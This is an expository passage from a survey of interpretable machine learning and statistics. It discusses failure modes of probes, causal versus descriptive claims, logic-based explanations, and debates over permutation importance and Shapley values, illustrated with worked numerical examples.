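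The first possible failure is *estimation error*. The team may have used too few sentences, or tried every layer and reported the best one without correcting for the number of attempts. The second is *misspecification*, where even the best admissible explanation has a high risk, for example because the layer encodes sentiment in a form that no linear map can read. More data will not help then, but a wider choice of explanations might. The third is *non-identifiability*, where several incompatible explanations share the lowest risk. Two directions in the activations might predict sentiment equally well, or two redundant pathways might each be enough to produce the behaviour that a circuit is meant to explain. The fourth is a *mismatch of estimand and claim*, which can occur even if the probe is accurate and unique. The probe measures whether someone can read sentiment from layer 8, but the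 announcement was that layer 8 computes it. It would be the same mistake to take a higher attribution in the left lung as proof that a model responds to the tumour.

Standard errors and corrections for multiple tests address estimation error. Comparison with a null model, such as the same network with random weights, exposes many mismatches. Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the deepest problem, because a narrow error bar around one explanation does not show whether others fit equally well.

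The framework is presented as tentative, and its scope excludes exploratory work and studies of what people understand. The risk is also an average over questions, which matters for safety because an explanation can have a very low risk and still be wrong about a rare kind of input, unless $\mu$ gives such inputs enough weight.

### Is description enough?

Méloux and colleagues agree with Bordt and colleagues about questions that don't involve interventions. But they object that many claims about networks have the form "this component implements this step". Such a claim implies that changing the component would change the step, and they argue that testing it requires adding a causal layer to the description.

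Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, develop this argument with the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. At the level of association, researchers find activations that predict refusal. At the level of intervention, they overwrite those activations and the rate of refusal changes. This shows that the activations affect refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they are the only mechanism. At the counterfactual level, researchers take a single prompt that got past the model's defences and ask which change would have made the model refuse it.

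Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. An activation may predict refusal only because something in an earlier layer affects both. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which a probe was accurate, but pushing the activations in the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This view seems too pessimistic for a single, specified edit, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot observe how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment. Their view is more convincing for concepts such as harmfulness, because nobody knows which edit would change that concept and nothing else.

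Bordt and colleagues extend their view to research on the inside of neural networks. They argue that probes are also statistics, and that researchers should again ask what each one means.

Part of this dispute is about words. A partial dependence curve already relies on altered inputs, so describing a function includes describing its response to them. Internal components are harder to include, because two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and a statistic that depends only on the function must have the same value for both. Bordt and colleagues allow for this in a footnote that replaces the function with the network's parameters. The effect of switching off a component is then a statistic in their sense, because it is a definite quantity that anyone with access to the network can calculate.

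Requiring a clear interpretation would stop the team with the sentiment probe from making its announcement, but the causal hierarchy is still useful because it also identifies the missing experiment. Description is enough to support claims about what a model outputs or what someone can read from its activations, but supporting a claim about what a part of the network does requires changing that part.

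### Proof instead of estimation

The logic-based school starts from the fact that a fitted model is a fully specified mathematical object, so a computer can in principle prove statements about it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that methods such as SHAP lack this rigour and can mislead people who make high-stakes decisions.

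Their basic concept is the *abductive explanation*. It is a set $S$ of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. For an input $v$ this means

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad x_S = v_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=f(v),$$

and the set must be minimal, so that removing any feature destroys the guarantee. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if only they change. The two are linked, because every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one.

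To find an abductive explanation, a program fixes all features at their actual values, then releases them one by one. After each release, a solver searches for an input that matches the features still fixed but receives a different prediction. If the solver finds one, the program fixes the feature again; otherwise the feature stays free. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes this approach for neural networks represented by linear constraints.

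Létoffé and colleagues use a model with two binary features to show how far the result can differ from a Shapley value. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is $-1/2$ when the second is 0 and $3/2$ when the second is 1. For the input $(1,1)$, the first feature alone guarantees the output, so changing the second would make no difference.

With all four inputs equally likely, the average output is $3/4$. Learning the first feature before the second raises the expected output by $1/4$, to 1. In the other order, learning the second feature raises it to $5/4$, and learning the first then lowers it by $1/4$. The first feature's two changes cancel, so its Shapley value is zero, while the irrelevant second feature gets $1/4$.

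Létoffé and colleagues regard this as a flaw in SHAP. They keep Shapley's formula but use the logical definition to score each set of features. If a set scored 1 for guaranteeing the prediction and 0 otherwise, for example, the first feature would receive all the credit. A statistician could reply that zero is the correct value of this estimand and that the mistake is reading it as "irrelevant", which Bordt and colleagues also list as a misreading. But people naturally read a zero that way, so the example is a serious warning for anyone who uses SHAP to decide which features to ignore.

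Proofs also have limits. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that an abductive explanation guarantees the predicted class but not the model's confidence. If a patient's predicted risk fell from 0.95 to 0.51, the patient could still be classified as high risk, which would satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee must also hold for every combination of values that the definition allows, including adults with the weight of an infant, and such cases can make the explanation include extra features. One input can also have several abductive explanations of different sizes, according to *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026).

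Length is another difficulty. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe an invented loan application for which a full guarantee might take six conditions, among them income, citizenship and length of employment. Probabilistic explanations, which researchers have studied for several years, accept a small chance of error in exchange for brevity. The user allows at most $k$ features, and the program looks for the set $S$ with the lowest *relevance error*,

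$$P_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(z)\neq f(x)\;\big|\;z_S=x_S\big].$$

This is the probability that a random applicant who matches this one on $S$ gets a different decision. In the example, the error is 0.02 with two conditions, a minimum income and a maximum debt-to-income ratio.

Koriche and colleagues extend the idea to numerical predictions with short linear formulas that must reproduce the model's output exactly for the input in question. An interest rate of 8% might break down into minus 3 points for low debt and plus 11 for a short credit history. For neural networks, minimising the relevance error of such a formula is too hard for exact solvers, so the researchers minimise its average squared error on randomly altered copies of the input. They prove that the relevance error is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times this average, where $\sigma$ controls how closely the copies resemble the original.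 With $k=2$ features, the factor is 4 for $\sigma=0$, where all inputs are equally likely, and about 1.1 for $\sigma=3$.

In the paper's experiments, this approach consistently had a lower relevance error than LIME, whose formulas did not reproduce the model's output at the input they explained. LIME sometimes had a lower average error on the altered copies, so which method does better depends partly on the error measure. The relaxation also makes the logical school more statistical, because relevance error is an estimand that depends on a chosen distribution, and the bound for a formula fitted to samples holds only with high probability.

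| View of an explanation | What it summarises | Where randomness enters | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic of a function | A model, often with an input distribution and one input | Only when an analyst approximates the distribution from data | Taking the number as the answer to a different question |
| Estimate of an expected value | The average change in a model's behaviour when one feature changes | The sample of data | Distance between the estimate and the true value |
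| Latent mask | The features needed to predict one outcome | The data, the masks and the imputed values | Poor fit to the outcomes, or selection of uninformative features |
| Surrogate model | A system's answers to a distribution of causal questions | The sample of questions and of recorded activations | Estimation error, misspecification, non-identifiability or a mismatched claim |
| Abductive explanation | Features that guarantee one prediction | Nowhere | A single counterexample |
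| Probabilistic explanation | A few features, or a short formula, that make one prediction likely | The distribution of inputs and the sample from it | The probability or expected size of a deviation from the prediction |

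## What separates interpretable machine learning from classical statistical modelling?

An ordinary regression coefficient fits several of these definitions. It summarises a function, estimates a population quantity, and usually comes with an error bar. Yet few people would call a regression in a medical journal IML. Statisticians have argued since at least 2001 about how the newer methods differ from their own. The argument was first about the models, before explanation methods were a field.

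### Two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described nature as a black box that turns inputs $x$ into outcomes $y$, and divided statisticians into two cultures by how they treat the box. Those in the *data modelling* culture assume a formula for its contents, such as a linear equation plus random noise, and estimate its parameters. Those in the *algorithmic modelling* culture treat the contents as unknown and look for any function that predicts $y$ well on new cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second, which he favoured.

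His main complaint was that conclusions from a data model are about the model's mechanism. They apply to nature only if the model's mechanism resembles nature's, and the usual checks were too weak to establish that. When he simulated data with seven input variables and gradually made the relationship less linear, standard tests did not reject the linear model until the relationship was extremely nonlinear. He wanted to judge models by their accuracy on held-out data instead.

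Breiman still wanted to understand nature, but he thought an accurate black box was a better source of information about it than a readable model that predicts badly. One of his examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. A logistic regression on all 19 variables lowered it to 17.4%, and a random forest lowered it to 12.3%. The regression's coefficients, divided by their standard errors, singled out variables 7 and 11, but a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. Permutation importance in the forest singled out variables 12 and 17, which are highly correlated, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%.

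This is good evidence that large coefficients can mislead, but weaker evidence that the forest found the right variables, because the gap between 17.4% and 12.3% amounts to about eight patients. Bradley Efron had analysed the same data earlier. In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, he pointed out that variable 12 or 17 had appeared important in 60% of his bootstrap samples and variable 19 in 59%, and he asked in what sense any of them was "important".

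### Prediction is the easiest task

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, traced much of the confusion to researchers mixing up two goals, explaining and predicting. By "explaining" she means testing a causal theory about the world, not explaining a model. The causal modeller starts from a theory, builds a formula to match it and tests existing hypotheses. The predictive modeller needs only associations, can take the formula from the data and predicts new cases. The goal even affects the choice of variables. A researcher explaining a wine's quality should include the barrel, but one predicting it while the grapes are still on the vine cannot.

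The two goals also call for different treatment of bias. For a new case with features $x$, the expected squared error of a prediction is

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\mathrm{Bias}^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x)),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is the noise that remains even with a perfect model. A causal modeller tries to keep the bias small, whereas a predictive modeller minimises the sum and will accept some bias if the variance falls by more. Suppose the risk of complications truly rises by 0.01 for each standard deviation of kidney impairment, and that impairment is unrelated to the other features. If the hospital's file is so small that the standard error of this coefficient is 0.02, estimating it adds about $0.02^2 = 0.0004$ to the expected error, while leaving it out adds only $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. The smaller model predicts better, although it wrongly implies that the kidneys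 make no difference.

Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, distinguished three tasks. *Prediction* forecasts outcomes for new cases, *estimation* describes the underlying surface of average outcomes, and *attribution* identifies which features matter, usually through significance tests. Traditional regression combines all three. For example, a logistic regression on 812 very sick newborns estimated 11 coefficients with standard errors, six of them significant, and predicted survival with an 18% error rate. Forests and neural networks aim directly at prediction.

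Efron suspects that machine learning methods do so well partly because a method can estimate rather badly and still predict well. With 25 draws from a normal distribution, the median's squared error as an estimate of the centre is 57% larger than the mean's. As a prediction of the next draw, the median is only 2% worse, because most of the error comes from the randomness of the draw itself.

Attribution is harder still, as Efron showed with the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, about half of whom had prostate cancer. A random forest trained on half the men misclassified only one of the other 51 and gave 348 genes a positive importance score. Efron deleted those genes and trained a new forest, which made no errors. This forest relied on 364 other genes, and after he deleted those as well, a third forest made one error. The *lasso*, a linear method whose penalty sets most coefficients to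 exactly zero, made 13 errors on the same test set. But when Efron applied it to all 102 men, the 29 genes it ranked highest differed strongly between patients and healthy men, and he considered them useful leads.

These results count against Breiman's claim that higher accuracy brings more reliable information about the mechanism. The importance scores may have described the first forest correctly, but they did not identify the genes that matter in prostate cancer, because many genes each carry a little of the same information. Efron's example also does not show that the lasso chose the right genes, since nobody knows which genes those are. The forest was also much less accurate when Efron trained it on the men with the lowest ID numbers and tested it on those with the highest. Its error rate rose from 2% to 24%, perhaps because the study's methods had changed slightly over time.

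On the growth of algorithmic modelling, Efron conceded that Breiman had been "more prescient than me".

### Who fixes the target, and when

In a textbook regression the parameter exists before anyone fits anything. If the linear model is true and the noise is normal, independent and of constant variance $\sigma^2$, the least-squares estimates follow a known distribution for a given table of features $\mathbf{X}$:

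$$\hat\beta\sim N\big(\beta,\ \sigma^2(\mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{X})^{-1}\big).$$

The formula for permutation importance, by contrast, contains the fitted model $f$, so its target is undefined until the model has been fitted. Many heat maps have no separately defined target.

In real regressions, analysts often depart from the textbook by looking at the data, dropping the variables that seem unimportant, and then reporting intervals as if they had planned the final model from the start. The first published analysis of the hepatitis data reduced the 19 variables to four. When Efron and Persi Diaconis repeated a similar selection on 500 bootstrap samples, none of the four was selected in more than 60% of them. In such a model, the data also determine which quantities the four coefficients represent.

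IML can also fix its target in advance. An analyst could define the importance of blood pressure as the difference in expected loss between the best possible predictor without it and the best possible predictor with it. Neither predictor is a fitted model, so the target is a property of the population, and the learner is used to estimate it. Whether the target is defined before or after fitting is therefore mostly a matter of habit. David Cox, a leading British statistician, made a related objection in his comment on Breiman's paper, saying that Breiman started from data when he would have preferred to start from a question.

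The known distribution in classical modelling is harder for interpretable machine learning to match. The regression formula is exact only under its assumptions, whereas a random forest assumes far less but has no such formula. Large-sample approximations and the bootstrap need weaker assumptions than the regression formula but also give weaker guarantees.

### The model as a tool or as the object

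Klein and colleagues drew a real distinction between explaining data and explaining a model, because the two questions have different right answers. If a bank's model refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know how the model used her income, even if the model describes actual repayment badly. If a second training run gives blood pressure a different role in surgical complications, an epidemiologist learns that at least one of the two answers is wrong, while an auditor just has a different model to explain.

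The two fields are not cleanly separated, though. Breiman analysed his random forest to learn about hepatitis. Statisticians have long examined fitted models by checking how much a single data point changes the result, and Molnar and colleagues note that IML took its methods for finding influential training examples from statistics.

### Why good predictors make biased estimates

Most flexible learners *regularise*, meaning they keep the fitted function from following the data too closely, for instance by penalising large coefficients. This deliberately introduces bias. In his 2001 comment, Efron called the twentieth century "100 years of unbiasedness" in statistics and warned that the new algorithms had to rely on biased estimation, for which there was little theory.

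Problems arise when an analyst uses such a learner as one step in estimating a parameter. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a higher dose of a drug lengthens a patient's stay, and the dose actually has no effect. Each additional unit of severity raises the average stay by one day and the average dose by half a unit. Severity and dose both have mean 0 and variance 1. The analyst uses a learner to predict the stay from severity, subtracts the prediction from the actual stay, and regresses the remainder on the dose.

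If the learner shrinks the effect of severity by 20%, to 0.8 days, then 0.2 days per unit of severity are left over. Because severity and dose go together, the regression credits some of this remainder to the drug:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D,\ 0.2\,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)}=0.2\times 0.5=0.1 \text{ days per unit of dose},$$

where $D$ is the dose and $X$ the severity. With 10,000 patients and a noise of two days, the standard error is 0.02, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.14 and excludes the true value of zero. More patients would not necessarily help. The errors of flexible learners typically shrink more slowly than the standard error does, so the interval can close in on a wrong value faster than the bias disappears.

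*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov et al., 2018) gives a general remedy. The analyst trains a second learner to predict the dose from severity, subtracts that prediction too, and regresses the leftover stay on the leftover dose. If the second learner also shrinks by 20%, the leftover dose contains 0.1 units of severity instead of 0.5, and the false effect drops from 0.1 days to about 0.026. This remaining bias is roughly proportional to the product of the two learners' errors. If both learners shrink by only 10%, the naive bias halves to 0.05, while the debiased one falls to about a quarter, 0.007. In large samples, under the method's other conditions, it is enough for each learner's error to fall faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which is much easier to achieve than the usual $n^{-1/2}$.

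Sample splitting deals with a second problem: a flexible learner partly fits the noise in its training data, which distorts the leftovers for those same patients. The analyst therefore trains both learners on one half of the patients and computes the leftovers on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Using only half the patients reduces the power to detect an effect, but swapping recovers most of that loss. Shmueli noted that this loss of power is why researchers who test theories seldom hold data back.

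Splitting the data also helps with multiple testing. Even if an analyst uses one part to pick the strongest of many useless features, a test of that feature at the 5% level on the other part rejects the null hypothesis only 5% of the time.

Debiasing requires the analyst to name the parameter first and, for a causal interpretation, to have measured everything that affects both dose and stay. It also makes sense only for questions about patients. If an auditor asks how the hospital's model uses severity, the uncorrected figure of 0.8 days is the right answer.

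### Models that belong to both camps

Klein and colleagues list *additive models* among the interpretable models of IML, yet these are also a standard tool of statistics. An additive model replaces each straight line of a regression with a curve:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+s_1(x_1)+\dots+s_p(x_p).$$

The curve for blood pressure can then rise at both ends, where readings are too low or too high. A statistician treats $s_j$ as an unknown function to estimate and draws a confidence band around it. Neural additive models, which come from machine learning, keep the same formula but fit each curve with a small neural network. Computing the partial dependence of feature $j$ from predictions alone also gives $s_j$, shifted by a constant, so this post hoc explanation recovers the parameter of the statistical model.

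Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020), in *Discussion of “Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution” by Bradley Efron*, disagreed with Efron about the size of the gap and saw "more of a continuum between the old and new methodology". Their view is perhaps unsurprising, since Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed additive models in the 1980s and Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence.

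The line gets thinner still once statisticians admit that their models are wrong. Allen and colleagues warn that coefficients measure the importance of features accurately only if the truth is at least roughly linear. Buja and colleagues (2019), in *Models as Approximations I*, asked what a coefficient means when it isn't. They define it as a property of the population, with no assumption that the linear model holds:

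$$\beta=\arg\min_b\ E\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big].$$

This is the linear function closest to the outcomes on average. It exists whether the true relationship is straight or curved, but it can depend on who is in the population. Suppose the risk of complications is 0.005 times the square of the patient's age in decades, which gives 4.5% at age 30 and 24.5% at age 70. In a hospital whose patients' ages are spread evenly around 30, the best line rises by 3 percentage points per decade. In one whose patients' ages are spread evenly around 70, it rises by 7. Both slopes are correct, and they differ even though ageing affects risk in the same way at both hospitals.

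LIME has the same structure, since the slope of its line depends on which altered copies of the input it samples. The regression approximates nature and LIME approximates a model, but each slope describes a line fitted under a particular distribution of inputs. When the true relationship is curved, the regression slope also varies with which ages happen to enter the sample. The textbook standard error omits this variation, but a bootstrap that resamples whole patients includes it.

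### Statistics is no gold standard

If IML is to borrow from statistics, it matters how well statistical methods work in practice. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Many readers mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and the American Statistical Association published a statement warning against this in 2016. The two probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses at the 5% level, of which 100 are real effects, and their tests detect half of the real ones. They can expect 50 true discoveries and 45 false ones, so the null hypothesis is true for nearly half of their significant results.

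Breiman recalled a study of university salaries in which a significant coefficient for gender was "accepted as gospel" as proof of discrimination. He doubted that the data could show whether there was discrimination, and he asked what inference meant when the sample was the entire faculty. Shmueli conjectured that social scientists almost always test causal hypotheses with regressions on observational data and rely on theory to justify the causal interpretation. Critics object to much the same inference when people read causes into a heat map.

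Cox defended mainstream statistics against Breiman but warned that its formal measures of uncertainty are often "lower bounds to real uncertainty", because they hold under idealised conditions. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) gives an idea of how much these measures can miss. Seventy research teams received the same brain scans of 108 people who had taken part in a gambling task, and each tested the same nine hypotheses, such as whether activity in a certain region rises with the size of a possible gain. No two teams processed the data in the same way. On average, a fifth of the teams reached a different verdict from the majority, and this happened even among teams whose intermediate brain maps were very similar. Pooling the teams' maps still revealed regions with a clear consensus, so the data were informative. But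 the p-values left out the variation between teams, because each team calculated its own as if its chain of choices were the only one possible.

Someone who tests a heat map makes the same kind of choices when picking a baseline, a smoothing method and a threshold, and a p-value calculated at the end doesn't account for any of them. The brain-imaging study also shows a strength of the classical approach. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues could count the disagreements only because everyone had to answer the same nine questions, written in advance.

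In the table, a difference of principle is one that would remain even if everyone followed the best available practice. A difference of habit would disappear if researchers changed their practices, and a difference of degree has intermediate cases.

| Difference | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the question: a population or one fitted model | Principle | The right answers differ, though researchers in either field can ask either question |
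| Aim of the fit: an accurate parameter or accurate predictions | Principle | With finite data, the better predictor can be the more biased estimator; debiasing helps only for a parameter named in advance |
| Timing of the target: before or after fitting | Habit | Regression analysts often select variables after seeing the data, and IML analysts can define importance without reference to a fitted model |
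| Model checking: tests of fit or held-out data | Habit | Both kinds of check are open to both fields |
| Reporting of uncertainty | Habit | Many explanations lack error bars that analysts could compute, and classical error bars leave out the analyst's own choices |
| Assumptions behind the error bar | Degree | They range from a fully specified linear model to the bootstrap, with weaker guarantees as the assumptions weaken |
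| Readability of the model | Degree | Additive models lie between a straight-line regression and a forest |

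## Does an explanation describe the model, the data or the world?

The distinction between questions about a fitted model and questions about a population is too coarse. A question about patients can concern those on file or everyone the hospital might treat. It can also concern what tends to accompany high blood pressure, or what would happen if a drug lowered it. Each of these questions has its own right answer, and in many of the long disputes over explanation methods, the researchers are trying to answer different questions.

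### Four answers about blood pressure

Suppose an all-knowing analyst compares a blood pressure of 150 mmHg with one of 140. If a clerk types 150 into the hospital's software instead of 140 and changes nothing else, the predicted risk of complications rises by 2.0 percentage points, which is a fact about the *fitted model*.

In the *dataset*, complications were 3.1 points more common among patients at 150 than among patients at 140. Anyone with the file can calculate this difference. It is the right target when someone is checking the records for errors, or when the file covers everyone of interest, as it does for the faculty in Breiman's salary example.

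In the *population*, the same difference is 2.6 points, which a real analyst could only estimate.

The fourth target is the effect of an *intervention*. A drug that lowers a patient's blood pressure from 150 to 140 might reduce the risk by only 1 point. Unrecorded kidney damage could raise both blood pressure and risk, and the drug would not repair it.

### Starting from the population

Scientists often analyse a fitted model and then write as if the result also held for the world. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) instead propose defining the question about the world first, then finding out whether a model can help to answer it.

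Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know how students' language skills relate to their maths skills. She has data from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. A linear regression of the maths grade on the Portuguese grade has a slope of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. If the relationship is linear, the slope is the answer to her question. A neural network that uses all the recorded features lowers the mean squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to anything about students. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such a model can represent the world only when the model is taken as a whole, so the researcher has to examine the whole function.

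She first writes her question as a population quantity, the average maths grade $Y$ of students with Portuguese grade $x$. The next step is to ask whether the best possible predictor could answer it. Under squared error, that predictor is $m(X)=E[Y\mid X]$, the average maths grade of students with a given set of features. Averaging it over everyone with the same Portuguese grade $X_p$ gives the quantity she wants:

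$$E[Y\mid X_p=x]=E\big[m(X)\mid X_p=x\big].$$

The best predictor, $m$, can answer the question. If it couldn't, no real model could, but since it can, she replaces $m$ with her neural network. Because the formula is continuous, a network close to $m$ gives an answer close to the truth. To estimate the average for a given Portuguese grade, she averages the network's predictions for all students with that grade. Some grades are rare, so she adds copies of the data with the Portuguese grade shifted by up to three points, which she assumes is about how noisy grades are.

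Two errors remain because the network differs from $m$ and the file differs from the population. In the example, most of the uncertainty came from the network, and the curve was reliable only for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. An interval that covers both errors also requires the untestable assumption that the learner finds $m$ on average over training sets.

The researcher could answer this question without a neural network, by averaging the actual maths grades of students with each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend using a model mainly when features are easy to collect but outcomes are not, for example because the outcomes are in the future. A model is also more useful for questions that involve many features at once, such as how much worse the best prediction becomes without the Portuguese grade.

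Their method differs from ordinary partial dependence in the averaging step. Partial dependence averages over all students, whatever their Portuguese grade. Suppose the hospital's model adds 0.002 to the risk for each mmHg of blood pressure and 0.003 for each year of age, and patients whose pressure is 10 mmHg higher are on average two years older. Partial dependence rises by 0.020 over those 10 mmHg. The conditional average rises by 0.026, because it includes the effect of the extra two years. If the model is accurate, 0.026 is the average difference in risk between patients whose pressures differ by 10 mmHg, while 0.020 is the model's response to blood pressure alone.

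For this reason, Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that scientific inference needs the conditional versions of explanation methods. An auditor, by contrast, may deliberately test a model on inputs that never occur. The auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or norms. Because a scientist hopes to learn from the model, they should have it audited first.

### Retired children and pregnant men

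Marginal methods, unlike conditional ones, ignore how features depend on one another, so they can create impossible people, such as pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, retired children.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), the first version of the warning by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, measured how correlated features distort permutation importance in a simulation with known weights. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and another had a weight of 1.2. Two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, and all the rest were independent. Permutation importance in random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the three other features with the same weight, and often above the feature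 with the larger weight. In a linear regression, it ranked every feature correctly. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible learner.

A second simulation shows the mechanism. The outcome depended only on feature 1, but feature 2 was strongly correlated with it, so the data lay along a diagonal and two corners of the feature space were almost empty. A decision tree's prediction in those corners is the average outcome of the training points in whichever leaf covers them. Some trees reach a corner by splitting on feature 1 and others by splitting on feature 2, so the forest's prediction there changes with feature 2 although the outcome does not. Shuffling feature 2 moves many points into those corners, which raises feature 2's importance above zero.

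Whether this is an error depends on what the score is meant to describe. The score is wrong as a description of the population, but the forest does respond to feature 2 in the empty corners, and an auditor might want to know that because a future patient's data could fall there.

Hooker and Mentch tried several alternatives. One draws new values of a feature from its distribution given the other features, so that no man becomes pregnant. Another removes the feature and trains the model again, and a third shuffles it before retraining. In their simulation all of these agreed on the ranking, and all gave the correlated pair less importance than its weights would suggest. For a linear model with squared error, the conditional version of permutation importance is

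$$2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j\mid X_{-j}),$$

which counts only the variation in feature $j$ that the other features cannot predict. The hospital's linear model gave blood pressure an importance of 0.0032. If blood pressure is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.9 with one other feature, only 19% of its variance is left once that feature is known, and the importance falls to about 0.0006. The coefficient is the same as before. The lower number measures what blood pressure contributes beyond its near-duplicate.

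If two features are correlated, each can look dispensable when the model is retrained without it, even if the pair together is essential. An analyst who isn't aware of this can discard both. Hooker and Mentch therefore advise also removing correlated features jointly. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important when they shuffled it but quite unimportant when they also retrained the random forest, presumably because other columns carry much of the same information.

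The conditional version also needs a model of how the features depend on one another, and that model can be wrong too. A common shortcut predicts the feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors. In an example with a correlation of 0.95, Borgonovo and colleagues found that this still produced some impossible values. They avoid such values by transforming each feature to follow a normal distribution, shuffling the errors on that scale and converting back. Their proof that the new points follow the original distribution assumes that the transformed features are jointly normal. Data with a strict rule such as "children are never retired" may not fit that assumption.

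They go too far in calling unrestricted shuffling flawed in general. Their paper cites a proof that one unrestricted importance index is zero exactly when the model does not depend on the feature. An auditor needs that property, and conditional methods lack it. If two columns are identical, each has zero conditional importance, however heavily the model relies on it.

### True to the model or true to the data?

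Shapley values lead to the same choice in a more contested form. They depend on $v(S)$, the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, and researchers fill in the unknown features in two ways:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=E\big[f(x_S,X_{-S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

The marginal version draws the unknown features from the whole population, while the conditional version draws them only from people who share the known values. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional", which could mislead readers because the method intervenes on the model's inputs, not on any patient.

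Suppose a model's output is a person's waist circumference, in standard deviations from the mean. The data also include body mass index (BMI), which has a correlation of 0.8 with waist, but the model ignores it. For someone one standard deviation above average on both, the marginal Shapley values are 1 for waist and 0 for BMI. In the conditional version, learning the BMI first raises the expected output to 0.8, and the waist then adds 0.2. In the other order, waist adds 1 and BMI adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives conditional Shapley values of 0.6 for waist and 0.4 for BMI.

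In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added BMI to the explanation but not to the model, the conditional values gave BMI credit and reduced the credit of the other features.

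Researchers disagree about whether such credit is a fault. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate. Some welcome the credit because it can reveal that a model depends on gender through a substitute, while others find it paradoxical that a feature should influence a model that never receives it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar split. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum prefer the marginal version in almost all cases because, they argue, the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the marginal version evaluates models where no data exist and can give correlated features implausibly large scores.

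Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the application. In their first case, a bank refuses a loan. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, and set the features to their averages in each order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value $\beta_j(x_j-E[X_j])$ is exactly how much the score falls when feature $j$ is set to its average. The test therefore measured the same quantity that was used to make the marginal ranking. The experiment still shows a drawback of the conditional version, because an applicant who follows it may change a feature that the model doesn't use.

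The second case is a search for genes that influence how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal values did, because they shared credit with correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. This is better evidence, since the correct genes were fixed independently of either method. Chen and colleagues also point out that the elastic net spreads its weights over correlated genes, so even marginal values share credit among them. Changing the learner can therefore have some of the same effect as changing the type of explanation.

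Choosing by application is sensible, but "true to the data" is too strong, because neither version of $v$ contains the actual outcomes. Conditional values combine the fitted model with the correlations among features, so if the model predicts badly, they accurately describe neither the model alone nor the disease. We can use them to learn about the population only if the model is close to the best possible predictor, which is the condition Freiesleben and colleagues set.

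*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) described the debate as ongoing, and *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposed a decomposition that unites the two versions. A simple alternative is to report both versions. In the waist example, a reader who sees both sets of scores can tell that the shift of 0.4 from waist to BMI is due entirely to their correlation.

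### A useful feature with no relation to the outcome

A *suppressor variable* is a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose a blood marker rises with a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's baseline differs by sex. Sex alone does not help predict who is ill, but a model given both sex and the marker can subtract the right baseline and predict the disease more accurately.

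Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, revised in April 2026, use a minimal version of this situation to criticise most of the field. The outcome $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and there are two features:

$$X_1=Y+H_1,\qquad X_2=H_2.$$

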